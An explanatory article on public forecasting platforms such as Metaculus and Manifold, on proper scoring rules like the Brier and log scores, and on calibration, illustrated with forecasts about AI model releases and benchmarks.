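# Public forecasting platforms, scoring rules and the calibration of forecasts about AI

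## Forecasting platforms and what they record

A forecasting platform is a website that collects probabilities about future events. Someone writes a question and the rules for settling it, forecasters enter a probability for each answer, and the site stores every entry with its date and time. Once the answer is known, the staff settle the question by its published rules, a step known as resolution, and everyone who took part gets a score. A single score means little, but a few hundred make a track record, which newspaper columnists and most experts do not have.

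Questions on forecasting platforms cover elections, epidemics, wars and prices. Metaculus, a San Francisco-based site whose forecasters are unpaid, also lists artificial intelligence among its main subjects. Its users have forecast when AI models will be released, how they will score on tests and what laws governments might pass about them.

### Origins

The scoring method is older than the forecasting websites. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted a way to grade forecasts such as a 70% chance of rain, which a single dry day does not prove wrong. Brier took the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, and averaged it over many forecasts. The method suited weather forecasting because forecasters made new predictions every day and could check them the next.

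Nobody graded political experts this way until the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking them for probabilities and recording their answers. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 experts, who on average did worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran forecasting tournaments on world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named roughly the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". The term refers to high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments and doesn't imply special knowledge of any subject, including AI.

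The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus in 2015, as the tournaments were ending. Good Judgment Open, a public site, grew out of Tetlock's project at about the same time.

### From a vague claim to a forecast

Nobody can score the sentence "AI may soon surprise us", because it has no date, people differ about what surprises them, and "may" is consistent with every outcome.

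Turning the sentence into a forecast requires an event, a deadline, a source that settles the outcome and a probability. For mathematics, one version is the Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best AI models solved under 2% of them when a user of Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, wrote a question about the same threshold. The Metaculus question replaces "surprise" with a score above 85% and "soon" with a date. The speaker still has to supply a probability, such as 14%, which was the Metaculus crowd's forecast at one point. The question resolved No, which makes it possible to score a forecast of 14% or 80%, but not a claim that it "may" happen.

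Rewriting a claim as a question that can be resolved loses some of its meaning. A mathematician might find a score of 50% on FrontierMath astonishing or be unimpressed by 90%, so the threshold is only a proxy for what the speaker cared about. A forecast also depends on the question's detailed criteria as much as on its headline, and two questions with nearly the same headline can concern different events. Manifold's question counted any fully automated method, with no limit on computing power, and accepted a credible blog post as proof. On Metaculus, forecasters listed a ban on the use of tools as a reason to expect a lower score.

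### One question from start to finish

On 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Metaculus user H559 opened the question that became *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023). Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus, and moderators select and edit the proposals. Unlike a binary question, which is answered yes or no, this continuous question had a date as its answer, so forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates ending on 15 May 2026. They could also put some probability on a later date or on no announcement.

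The RAND Forecasting Initiative needed a paragraph to define "GPT-5" for *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023), a binary question about that year. The model had to be open to anyone, free or by subscription. A successor to GPT-4 under another name would count, but an update such as "GPT-4.5" would not. Six days after the question opened, the staff added a ruling that a release by Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, would also qualify, because someone had asked. The question drew 988 forecasts from 176 people, and the crowd's final forecast was a 2.27% chance of a release in 2023. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* required that consumers have access in at least four of nine named countries. These differences did not matter because OpenAI announced and released GPT-5 on the same day. With a staged launch, the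 announcement and release could have had different dates and produced different answers.

Metaculus hides the crowd's combined forecast for a while after a question opens, so that early forecasts do not influence later ones. For the GPT-5 question, this period apparently lasted a day.

The **community prediction** that Metaculus shows visitors combines all users' forecasts on a question. It is a median, or middle value, that gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. Metaculus illustrates this with three people forecasting a binary question. Alex says 80% and Bailey 60%, so the community prediction starts at 70%. On the second day Cedar joins with 20%, and it falls to 60%. It would also have fallen to 60% if Cedar had said 1%, because a median has the advantage that one extreme forecast can't move it far. On the fourth day Bailey withdraws, and it drops to 50%. The earlier figures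 stay as they were because nobody can edit past forecasts, and the record would be of little use if they could.

Forecasters can change their entries until a question closes, and the crowd's view of GPT-5 changed considerably over two years. Indirect evidence for the early period comes from two side questions, both titled *When will GPT5 be announced?* (2023), which Metaculus tied to other possible events of 2023 and closed around New Year 2024. An undated later copy of the main Metaculus question shows 996 forecasters, and the final count was 1,229.

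| Stage | Median date | Middle half of the probability | Chance of a date after 15 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around New Year 2024, side question on a deepfake in the news | 25 Aug 2024 | 18 May 2024 to 10 Feb 2025 | 6.3% |
| Around New Year 2024, side question on legislation | 22 Jan 2025 | 15 Jun 2024 to 30 Aug 2025 | 10.8% |
| Main question, 996 forecasters | 5 Jul 2025 | 1 May to 30 Sep 2025 | 4.3% |
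| Main question, final figures | 14 Aug 2025 | 30 Jul to 12 Sep 2025 | 2.4% |

**Closing and resolution.** OpenAI announced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Metaculus administrators, the only people who can resolve questions on the platform, entered that date as the answer. The final median forecast was off by a week.

Metaculus gave the community prediction a baseline score of 7.0 and a peer score of 59.2. The baseline score compares a forecast with probability spread evenly over the whole date range, which would earn zero. The peer score measures how much better or worse a forecaster did than the others on the same question. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the median baseline score on continuous questions up to November 2023 was 14 and the median peer score was 3. The crowd therefore did far better than its typical member but only modestly better than an even spread.

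The crowd missed by a week but scored only 7, partly because Metaculus averages the score over every moment from a question's opening to its scheduled close. The long stretch in which people expected GPT-5 too early therefore counts in full. The question also resolved 280 days before its scheduled close on 14 May 2026, and those days, about a quarter of its planned duration, enter the average as zeros. Without them the score would have been about 9.

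Days after an early resolution count as zero because a question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can resolve early only as a Yes. If those days were dropped instead, forecasters could gain by claiming near certainty at the start and backing down later. The rule also makes scores on date questions hard to interpret. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) is a question about the programming olympiad that qumeric opened in September 2022 and set to close at the end of 2079. It resolved in February 2025, so under the same rule roughly 96% of its planned life counts as zero, and even an excellent forecast would have earned almost no points.

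Metaculus leaves some questions unscored, though the forecasts on them remain visible. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question does not fit them. *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* (Barnett, 2021) drew forecasts from 37 people and was resolved as Ambiguous on 1 January 2023. Administrators annulled *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (Metaculus, 2024), which concerned a threshold of computing power, when the crowd forecast was 90%.

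### Kinds of platform

Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and the RAND Forecasting Initiative (until recently INFER) ask forecasters for probabilities without requiring them to stake money. Forecasters compete for rankings, and on Metaculus also for medals and for cash prizes in tournaments. Manifold is a market that uses play money, while Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. In expert panels and surveys, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI and the AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning researchers, the organisers choose whom to ask and collect answers at intervals. These surveys therefore record what a known group believed at a known date, whereas open platforms continuously record the forecasts of anyone who chooses to take part.

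On a market, people read the crowd's probability from the price of a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 19 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects 30 cents back on average, so she buys and pushes the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% sells and pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance. Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) stood at 19% at one point in the summer. The market resolved No, and OpenAI launched the model a week after the deadline.

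A contract's price can be a misleading estimate of probability when the payout is years away. Suppose every trader thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening within five years, but the contract trades at 5 cents. To correct the price, someone has to buy the opposite contract for 95 cents and wait five years for a dollar, a return of about 1% a year. A savings account may well pay more, so the price can stay at 5 cents unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Questions about the distant future of AI have this problem. Metaculus avoids it because its forecasters tie up no money, but that also means a careless forecaster loses only points.

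### AI systems among the forecasters

For most of this history the forecasters were people, but by late 2026 AI systems were forecasting on the same platforms. In February, Metaculus launched FutureEval, a running comparison in which AI models answer the site's questions from a standard prompt (Metaculus, 2026). It includes bot tournaments with $175,000 a year in prizes. In early September, two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and machines, according to the AFP report *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* in The Straits Times. The blog Astral Codex Ten has announced a 2027 contest on Metaculus with a $10,000 prize pool. AI agents may enter and win, and Metaculus will post its own AI forecasts on every question.

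AFP reports that AI-assisted trading is increasingly common on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, which millions of Americans use. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting start-up Preseen, told the agency that AI systems would soon dominate these markets, though he has an interest in saying so. Prices there already combine human and machine judgement in proportions that outsiders cannot see.

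Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default. But the filter applies to accounts, so a person who asks a chatbot for a number and enters it under their own name still counts as a human forecaster.

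## Proper scoring rules

A forecasting platform needs a rule that turns a person's or program's stated probability and the outcome into a score. Forecasters who know the rule can adjust their forecasts to suit it. In his 1950 paper, Brier complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. He called forecasting for the score "hedging" or "playing the system", and he wanted a scoring rule that gave nobody a reason to do it.

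Under a **proper scoring rule**, a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting a probability other than the one she believes. The rule is **strictly proper** if every other report makes her expected score worse. The expected score is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own probabilities. A forecaster with badly mistaken beliefs therefore still expects to do best by reporting them, and she discovers the mistake when her forecasts are scored.

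The standard reference is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, published as a technical report in 2005 and as a journal article in 2007. They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to I. J. Good in 1952. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, whereas lower is better for the Brier score as most people now use it.

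### Why honesty gives the best Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. Her Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. She gives the first case probability q and the second 1 − q, so her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives the proof in this form for a benchmark on which AI agents forecast Polymarket questions. The term q(1 − q) depends only on her belief, so her report can't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Her expected score is therefore best only when she reports q, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

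The same formula gives the expected penalty for reporting a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. Shading a forecast by 5 percentage points adds 0.0025 to the expected score, and shading it by 30 points adds 0.09. The penalty is large for gross exaggeration, but rounding 68% to 70% adds almost nothing, so a forecaster has little incentive to worry about the difference.

### Scores that reward exaggeration

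Scoring people by the plain gap between probability and outcome, without squaring it, rewards exaggerated confidence. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a gap of 0.3 with probability 70% and a gap of 0.7 with probability 30%, which averages 0.42. If she says 100% instead, she expects no gap 70% of the time and a gap of 1 otherwise, which averages 0.30, a better score.

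| Report by someone who believes 70% | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score | Expected share of wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Absolute error fails in this way generally, because its expected value, q + p(1 − 2q), is a straight line in p. The best report is therefore 100% for anyone who thinks the event is more than 50% likely, and 0% for anyone who thinks it is less likely than that. A platform that used this rule would collect very few forecasts between 0% and 100%. Meteorologists have mostly avoided this problem, and Wilson (2008), in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts*, counted most of the scores in common use as proper.

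The last column of the table shows how often forecasts are wrong when any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes". Several papers on AI forecasting report accuracy, which is how often they are right. Accuracy is proper, because reporting one's true probability never gives a worse expected score than reporting another, but it isn't strictly proper, because forecasts of 60% and 100% score the same. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure on binary questions.

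Improper rules also mislead people who have no intention of gaming them. Gneiting and Raftery analyzed 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. Each forecast consisted of five runs of a weather model, and the runs agreed too closely. Their average was typically off by 3.30 millibars, while the typical spread among them was only 2.13. On these figures, a probability distribution based on the five runs had to be about 1.55 times as wide as the runs suggested.

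Gneiting and Raftery then looked for the factor that gave the best average score under each of six rules. The best factors under the four proper rules ranged from 1.62 to 2.41. One of the two improper rules scored a forecast by the probability it put within one millibar of the actual pressure. Its best factor was 0.02, which gives a forecast with practically no uncertainty. Three meteorologists had proposed that rule in 1999 and used it to assess forecasts of this kind.

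### Reading a Brier score

A forecaster who is always certain and right gets a Brier score of 0, and one who is always certain and wrong gets 1. Someone who always says 50% gets exactly 0.25, whatever happens. Metaculus also gives a benchmark for random guessing, which scores worse on average than always saying 50%. Forecasts drawn uniformly between 0 and 100% average one third, because p² and (1 − p)² both average one third over that range.

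Brier's own figures are twice as large as modern ones because he added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which gave a scale from 0 to 2. His paper includes ten real forecasts from a period in which it rained three times. On the modern scale the forecaster scored 0.095. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, and a constant forecast of the long-run average, if that were 20%, would have scored 0.22. The forecaster could therefore have gained about 0.01 by recognising a wet spell and much more by picking out the wet days. Brier thought that anyone who tried to beat the system by entering only zeros and ones would soon find he was "fooling nobody but himself". When the Weather Bureau tried the score out, he attributed some of the early complaints to forecasters' disillusionment at discovering how seldom they could predict rain with confidence.

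A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing which questions it covers. If events of some kind happen with frequency q, a forecaster who always reports that base rate has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A forecaster with no particular insight can therefore score below 0.05 on unlikely events, while a very good one scores 0.15 on close elections.

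### The log score

The main alternative, which Good proposed in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed, so that lower is better, it is usually called log loss. It equals −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69. Log loss is also strictly proper, because setting the slope of the expected loss, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), to zero gives a single minimum at p = q.

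Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 8%, and it happens. Both were badly surprised, but the second had given it four times the probability.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | 3.91 |
| 8% | 0.846 | 2.53 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 1.61 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.22 |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 8%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are similar, at 0.960 and 0.846, but their log losses differ by 1.39. Forecasts of 20% and 80% would also differ by 1.39 in log loss, because the difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is four in both cases. The difference in Brier score, however, is more than five times as large between 20% and 80% as between 2% and 8%.

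Two strictly proper rules can rank the same people differently. Suppose Dana gave 2% and Eli gave 8% to an event that happened, and they gave 80% and 50% to a second event that also happened. Dana has the better average Brier score, 0.50 against 0.55, but Eli has the better average log loss, 1.61 against 2.07. Properness guarantees that neither could expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs under either rule. It doesn't determine how much each kind of error should count, so it doesn't settle which of them is the better forecaster.

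Gneiting and Raftery discuss a way to make the choice between proper scoring rules concrete. People act on a forecast when it passes some threshold, which differs from person to person. One takes an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 10%, while another cancels a wedding only if it is above 90%. A proper score for binary questions adds up the losses from the bad decisions a forecast would cause across all these thresholds, and proper rules differ only in how heavily they weight each one. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a decision with a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50% threshold.

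The log score therefore suits rare events better, at least when the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters, as it does for insurers and people assessing disasters. An example from Paleka and colleagues shows how little such questions can affect the Brier score. In a set of 100 questions, half are coin flips and half concern events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips, and averages a Brier score of 0.125. Another has no insight into the rare events but lowers the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10, which appears clearly better. On log loss the two would be nearly level, at 0.35 and 0.34, if the second forecaster's improvement came from well-calibrated forecasts of about 18% and 82%.

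Because of this sensitivity, a single question can decide the result. Someone who gives a 0% chance to an event that then happens has an infinite log loss, and no number of later successes will bring the average down. People who use the score often limit how extreme a forecast can be. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the worst possible loss is about 6.9, which is still about ten times the loss for a forecast of 50%.

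Brier and log are only two of infinitely many strictly proper rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the first general description of these rules, for questions with a finite list of answers, to McCarthy in 1956 and the complete one to Gneiting and Raftery. Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with belief q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which forms a dome when plotted against q. If she reports a fixed p whatever her belief, her expected score follows a straight line that touches the dome at q = p and lies above it everywhere else. Lower Brier scores are better, so a dishonest report always worsens her expected score. Any other smooth dome with no straight segments produces another strictly proper rule in the same way.

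### Forecasts of numbers and dates

The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) extends the Brier score to continuous questions, such as the date of GPT-5's announcement, by treating them as many binary ones. A forecast spread over a range of dates implies a probability that the event will have happened by 1 March, another that it will have happened by 2 March, and so on. CRPS is the average of the Brier scores for all these thresholds, and lower is again better.

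A simplified version that divides a year into quarters shows the arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster gives a model a 10% chance of being released in the first quarter, 20% in the second, 40% in the third and 30% in the fourth. The chance of a release is then 10% by the end of March, 30% by the end of June and 70% by the end of September. If the company releases the model in August, the outcomes for those dates are no, no and yes. The three Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, and their average is 0.063. The full CRPS applies the same calculation to every point in the range instead of three.

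Another forecaster also gives the third quarter 40% but puts the other 60% on the first. Her implied probabilities are 60%, 60% and 100%, and her average is 0.24, nearly four times as bad. Both forecasters have the same log loss, 0.92, because both gave 40% to the quarter in which the release took place.

Statisticians disagree about which treatment is right. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count in judging a scientist's conclusions. A rule that obeys this principle is called local, and Bernardo proved that, under some technical conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper local rule. The argument for locality is that probability placed on things that didn't happen is wrong, wherever the forecaster put it. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's principle debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for the opposite.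 If the temperature reaches 30 degrees, those scientists want to give more credit to someone who expected 29 than to someone who expected 10. The dispute doesn't arise on binary questions, because the probability of Yes determines the probability of No.

Practical experience favours CRPS to some extent. In the air-pressure study, optimising the log score produced the widest distributions, with a factor of 2.41 against 1.62 for CRPS. In a few cases the model's five runs almost coincided and the actual pressure fell outside them. The log score penalised these misses so heavily that widening every forecast improved the overall result. A forecasting challenge at a 2005 workshop in Southampton exposed another weakness of the log score. For a continuous quantity, the score uses the height of the probability curve at the answer, which has no upper limit. When the possible answers are a known list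 of separate values, entrants can gain by placing tall, thin spikes on them. CRPS depends on how much probability lies below each threshold, so entrants gain nothing from the height of a spike.

Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, wrote the code for its 2023 analysis of AI forecasts. In the comments under that analysis, he said he found local scoring rules more intuitive and better founded in theory, but thought they probably added noise in practice. He also said most forecasters didn't share his intuition.

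Comparisons between CRPS and the Brier score need caution. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1 before calculating CRPS, which puts both scores on the same scale, and it called them "roughly comparable". But an uninformed forecast scores differently under the two rules. A forecast spread evenly over the whole range has a CRPS of 0.083 if the answer falls in the middle and 0.333 if it falls at one end, whereas a 50% forecast on a binary question always has a Brier score of 0.25. CRPS also depends on the range the question writer chose, and doubling that range would halve the score of the same forecast.

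### Where the guarantee stops

Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts when forecasters care only about their expected score. A contestant who wants first prize may do better with forecasts more extreme than her beliefs, an official may fear blame for one obvious miss, and a campaigner may want a number that alarms people. Under a proper rule, shading their forecasts worsens their expected scores, but the loss is small and they may accept it.

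Adjusting a proper score can also make it improper. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have achieved. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such ratios are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. But Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier skill score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

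Wrong resolutions are a more serious problem for forecasting platforms. Paleka and some of his colleagues had earlier found error rates of 1 to 5% when they used an AI search tool to resolve questions, and they note that Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or disputed rulings. Paleka and colleagues calculated how such errors affect the log score in a simple model where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a fixed share η of questions, chosen at random, resolve the wrong way. An honest, perfectly informed forecaster then has an expected log loss of 1/2 + η. An equally informed forecaster can lower that loss by reporting t in place of any lower probability and 1 − t in place of any higher one. The best value of t is 2η/(1 + 2η). If 5% of resolutions are wrong, this is about 9%, and the expected loss falls from 0.550 to 0.545.

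That gain is tiny, and with 1% of resolutions wrong it shrinks to 0.0002. But the damage occurs on near-certain questions, and this model has few of them. If an event has a true chance of 0.1% and the platform gets 1% of resolutions wrong, the chance that the question will *resolve* Yes is about 1.1%. A forecaster who enters 1.1% instead of 0.1% cuts her expected log loss by about a fifth. Her expected Brier score improves by only 0.0001, so bad resolutions matter much less under the Brier score.

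The rules remain proper in these cases, but they reward an honest probability that the staff will enter "Yes". A reader who takes that number as the chance of the event itself will be slightly misled. Questions that staff leave unscored cause a similar problem. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and the staff would annul the question half the time if it happened but never if it didn't. Only a third of the scored cases would be Yes, so the best report is 33%.

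### Five proper rules, five different forecasters

Properness identifies the best report but doesn't describe how a forecaster learns to produce it. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the choice of rule affects that learning. The group, which included Tetlock, trained copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 binary questions about news events and tested them on another 965. For each question, the model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and produced eight answers. The training procedure scored each answer against the known outcome and made the model more likely to repeat the reasoning in answers that scored above the average of the eight.

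The copies differed only in the scoring rule used to train them. One trained on the log score, another on the Brier score and a third on the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). This division makes an otherwise improper rule strictly proper. The other two copies used rules that weight the thresholds described above unevenly. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates on those near 50%. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies.

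| Rule used in training | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |

Training on any of the rules improved the model's Brier score, and for four of them the differences between rules were much smaller than the gain from training. Training on Beta(8,8) improved the score less and hardly improved calibration. This is plausibly because only 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes, so many good forecasts were well below 50%, where this rule gives little weight to errors.

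Scoring rules with the same ideal answer can still train a model differently because training stops long before the model reaches that ideal. If an event happens and two of the eight answers were 2% and 8%, their log scores differ a lot and their Brier scores only a little, so the copies trained on these two rules learn different amounts from the same pair. The copies also came to write answers of very different average lengths, from about 360 tokens (word fragments) for the spherical rule to about 2,700 for Beta(8,8). They therefore used different amounts of computing, which could account for part of the difference between them.

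The main comparison trained only one model per scoring rule, so chance could explain small differences between them. Turtel and colleagues checked this by training a model three times with the log score and three times with the Brier score. On average, the log-trained models had a slightly better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), so training on the Brier score didn't reliably produce the best Brier score.

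The make-up of the errors was more stable. The group used a statistical model to separate random scatter in the forecasts from variation that tracked the outcomes. The Brier-trained models made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained models had less scatter and less tendency to err in one direction. Combining several answers partly cancels scatter. In the main comparison, taking the median of five answers lowered the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

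## Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can earn the same Brier score for different reasons. One may tell likely events from unlikely ones well but have poor calibration, because they exaggerate every probability. The other may state modest probabilities that match how often the events happen but have poor discrimination, because those probabilities hardly vary from question to question.

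A forecaster is **calibrated** if, for each probability she uses, events happen as often as she said they would. For example, about 70% of the events she called 70% likely happen. Calibration describes a collection of forecasts, so it can't be judged from a single one. The events need not resemble each other, and a group of 70% forecasts can include an election, a storm and the release of an AI model. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid noted that calibration requires neither repeated trials under constant conditions nor a "true" probability for each event.

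**Discrimination** is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

### Reading a calibration chart

A calibration chart divides forecasts by probability, usually into ten groups from 0–10% to 90–100%, and plots the share of events in each group that happened against the group's probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* attributes this procedure to psychologists and uses the midpoint of each group as its probability. The group's average forecast is safer. If all of someone's forecasts in the top group are 99% and 99% of those events happen, a midpoint of 95% makes the forecaster look too cautious.

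A point below the diagonal means events happened less often than the forecaster said. Overconfident forecasters produce a line flatter than the diagonal, because the events they call very likely happen less often than stated and the events they call very unlikely happen more often. Underconfident forecasters produce a steeper line. If the whole line lies below the diagonal, the forecaster expects too many things to happen.

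A forecaster who answers every question with the correct base rate is perfectly calibrated, because the only point on her calibration chart lies on the diagonal. But her forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

### Murphy's three parts of the Brier score

In 1973 Allan Murphy found a way to measure both qualities from the same score:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

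Suppose a forecaster answers N questions using a handful of different probabilities. She uses the probability Pₖ on nₖ questions, and a share fₖ of those resolve Yes. Across all N questions, the share that resolve Yes is f. The three parts are then

- calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − Pₖ)²
- discrimination = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²
- uncertainty = f(1 − f)

On the chart, calibration error is the average squared distance from the points to the diagonal, and discrimination is the average squared distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Murphy called discrimination "resolution", a word that forecasting platforms use for settling a question.

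Three hypothetical forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 30 resolve Yes. Forecaster A gives every question a 30% chance. Forecaster B says 10% on 60 questions, of which 6 resolve Yes, and 60% on the other 40, of which 24 resolve Yes. Forecaster C sorts the questions into the same two groups but says 5% and 80%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
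|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 30% on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B: 10% and 60% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C: 5% and 80% | 0.0175 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.1675 |

B's discrimination is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)², or 0.06. C has the same discrimination because she sorted the questions the same way. Her calibration error is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.05)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.8)², or 0.0175, nearly all of it from the events she called 80% likely. Some researchers, including Turtel and colleagues in their training experiment, average the gaps without squaring them, which would give C an error of 0.11.

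A is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing beyond the base rate. C is miscalibrated but still beats A, because separating the more likely events from the less likely ones helps her score more than exaggerating the probabilities hurts it. If she had exaggerated further and said 0% and 100%, her calibration error would have been 0.07 and her score would have been 0.22, which is worse than A's.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the formula in a simpler way, which these three forecasters also illustrate. Calibration error is a forecaster's score minus the score she would have had if she had replaced each probability with how often the event happened when she gave that probability. C's corrected forecasts are the same as B's, so C's calibration error is 0.1675 − 0.15 = 0.0175. Discrimination is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus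 the corrected score, which is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06. The same subtractions work for any other score, including the log score and CRPS.

The split becomes unreliable when forecasters use many different probabilities. If C had entered 100 distinct numbers, each would have had its own group, with a frequency of 0% or 100%. The formula would then wrongly show perfect discrimination and count her entire Brier score as calibration error. Analysts therefore group similar forecasts, but then Murphy's three parts no longer add up exactly to the original score, and the results depend on the grouping.

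### Scores on different sets of questions

Brier scores are not comparable across sets of questions with different base rates, because the uncertainty term depends on the base rate. Suppose a platform splits the example from Paleka and colleagues into two tournaments, one for the coin flips and one for the events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only the base rate would score 0.0475 on the rare events. That looks three times as good as a score of 0.15 on the coin flips, which requires real insight.

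The disputed Brier score of 0.207 for Metaculus's forecasts about AI is also hard to judge without knowing what share of the questions resolved Yes. If half did, always forecasting the base rate would score 0.25, so 0.207 would be a modest success. If only a fifth did, the same strategy would score 0.16, and 0.207 would be a failure.

Combining the two tournaments doesn't remove the difficulty. Paleka and colleagues say that skill on very rare events can never make up for failing to distinguish 40% events from 60% events. With equal numbers of each kind, distinguishing 40% from 60% improves the score by 0.01. Perfect foresight on events with base rate b improves it by b(1 − b), which is less than 0.01 only if b is below about 1%. So their statement holds for events that rare, but not for the 5% events in their example.

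Mixed sets can also exaggerate discrimination. If a forecaster says 50% on every coin flip and 5% on every rare event, Murphy's formula gives her a discrimination of 0.05, almost as high as B's. But she has only told the two kinds of question apart, and can't tell which events of either kind will happen.

Siegert therefore recommends comparing forecasts with the best easily available alternative, which often isn't the overall base rate. He analysed forecasts of average European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear trend. Their discrimination, measured by CRPS, was 0.079 degrees against the long-run range of temperatures, but only 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Nearly half of the apparent skill was available to anyone who knew the previous summer's temperature. Forecasts of anything that rises steadily, such as AI models' test scores,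 have the same weakness. Another remedy is to adjust scores for question difficulty.

### How many forecasts it takes

A calibration chart based on few forecasts mostly reflects luck. Suppose a forecaster says 80% and such events do happen 80% of the time. In a set of 20 forecasts, the events would usually happen 13 to 19 times, or 65% to 95% of the time. For larger samples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/n) . This falls to 10 percentage points at roughly 60 forecasts, which is about how many it takes at that level to tell an 80% hit rate from a 90% one.

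Even 60 forecasts is a bare minimum. With that many, someone whose true hit rate is 90% would have only about an even chance of landing outside the margin, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 110 forecasts. A chart with ten points therefore needs several hundred forecasts in all. Very low probabilities need more, and telling 1% from 2% takes nearly 400 forecasts at that level alone.

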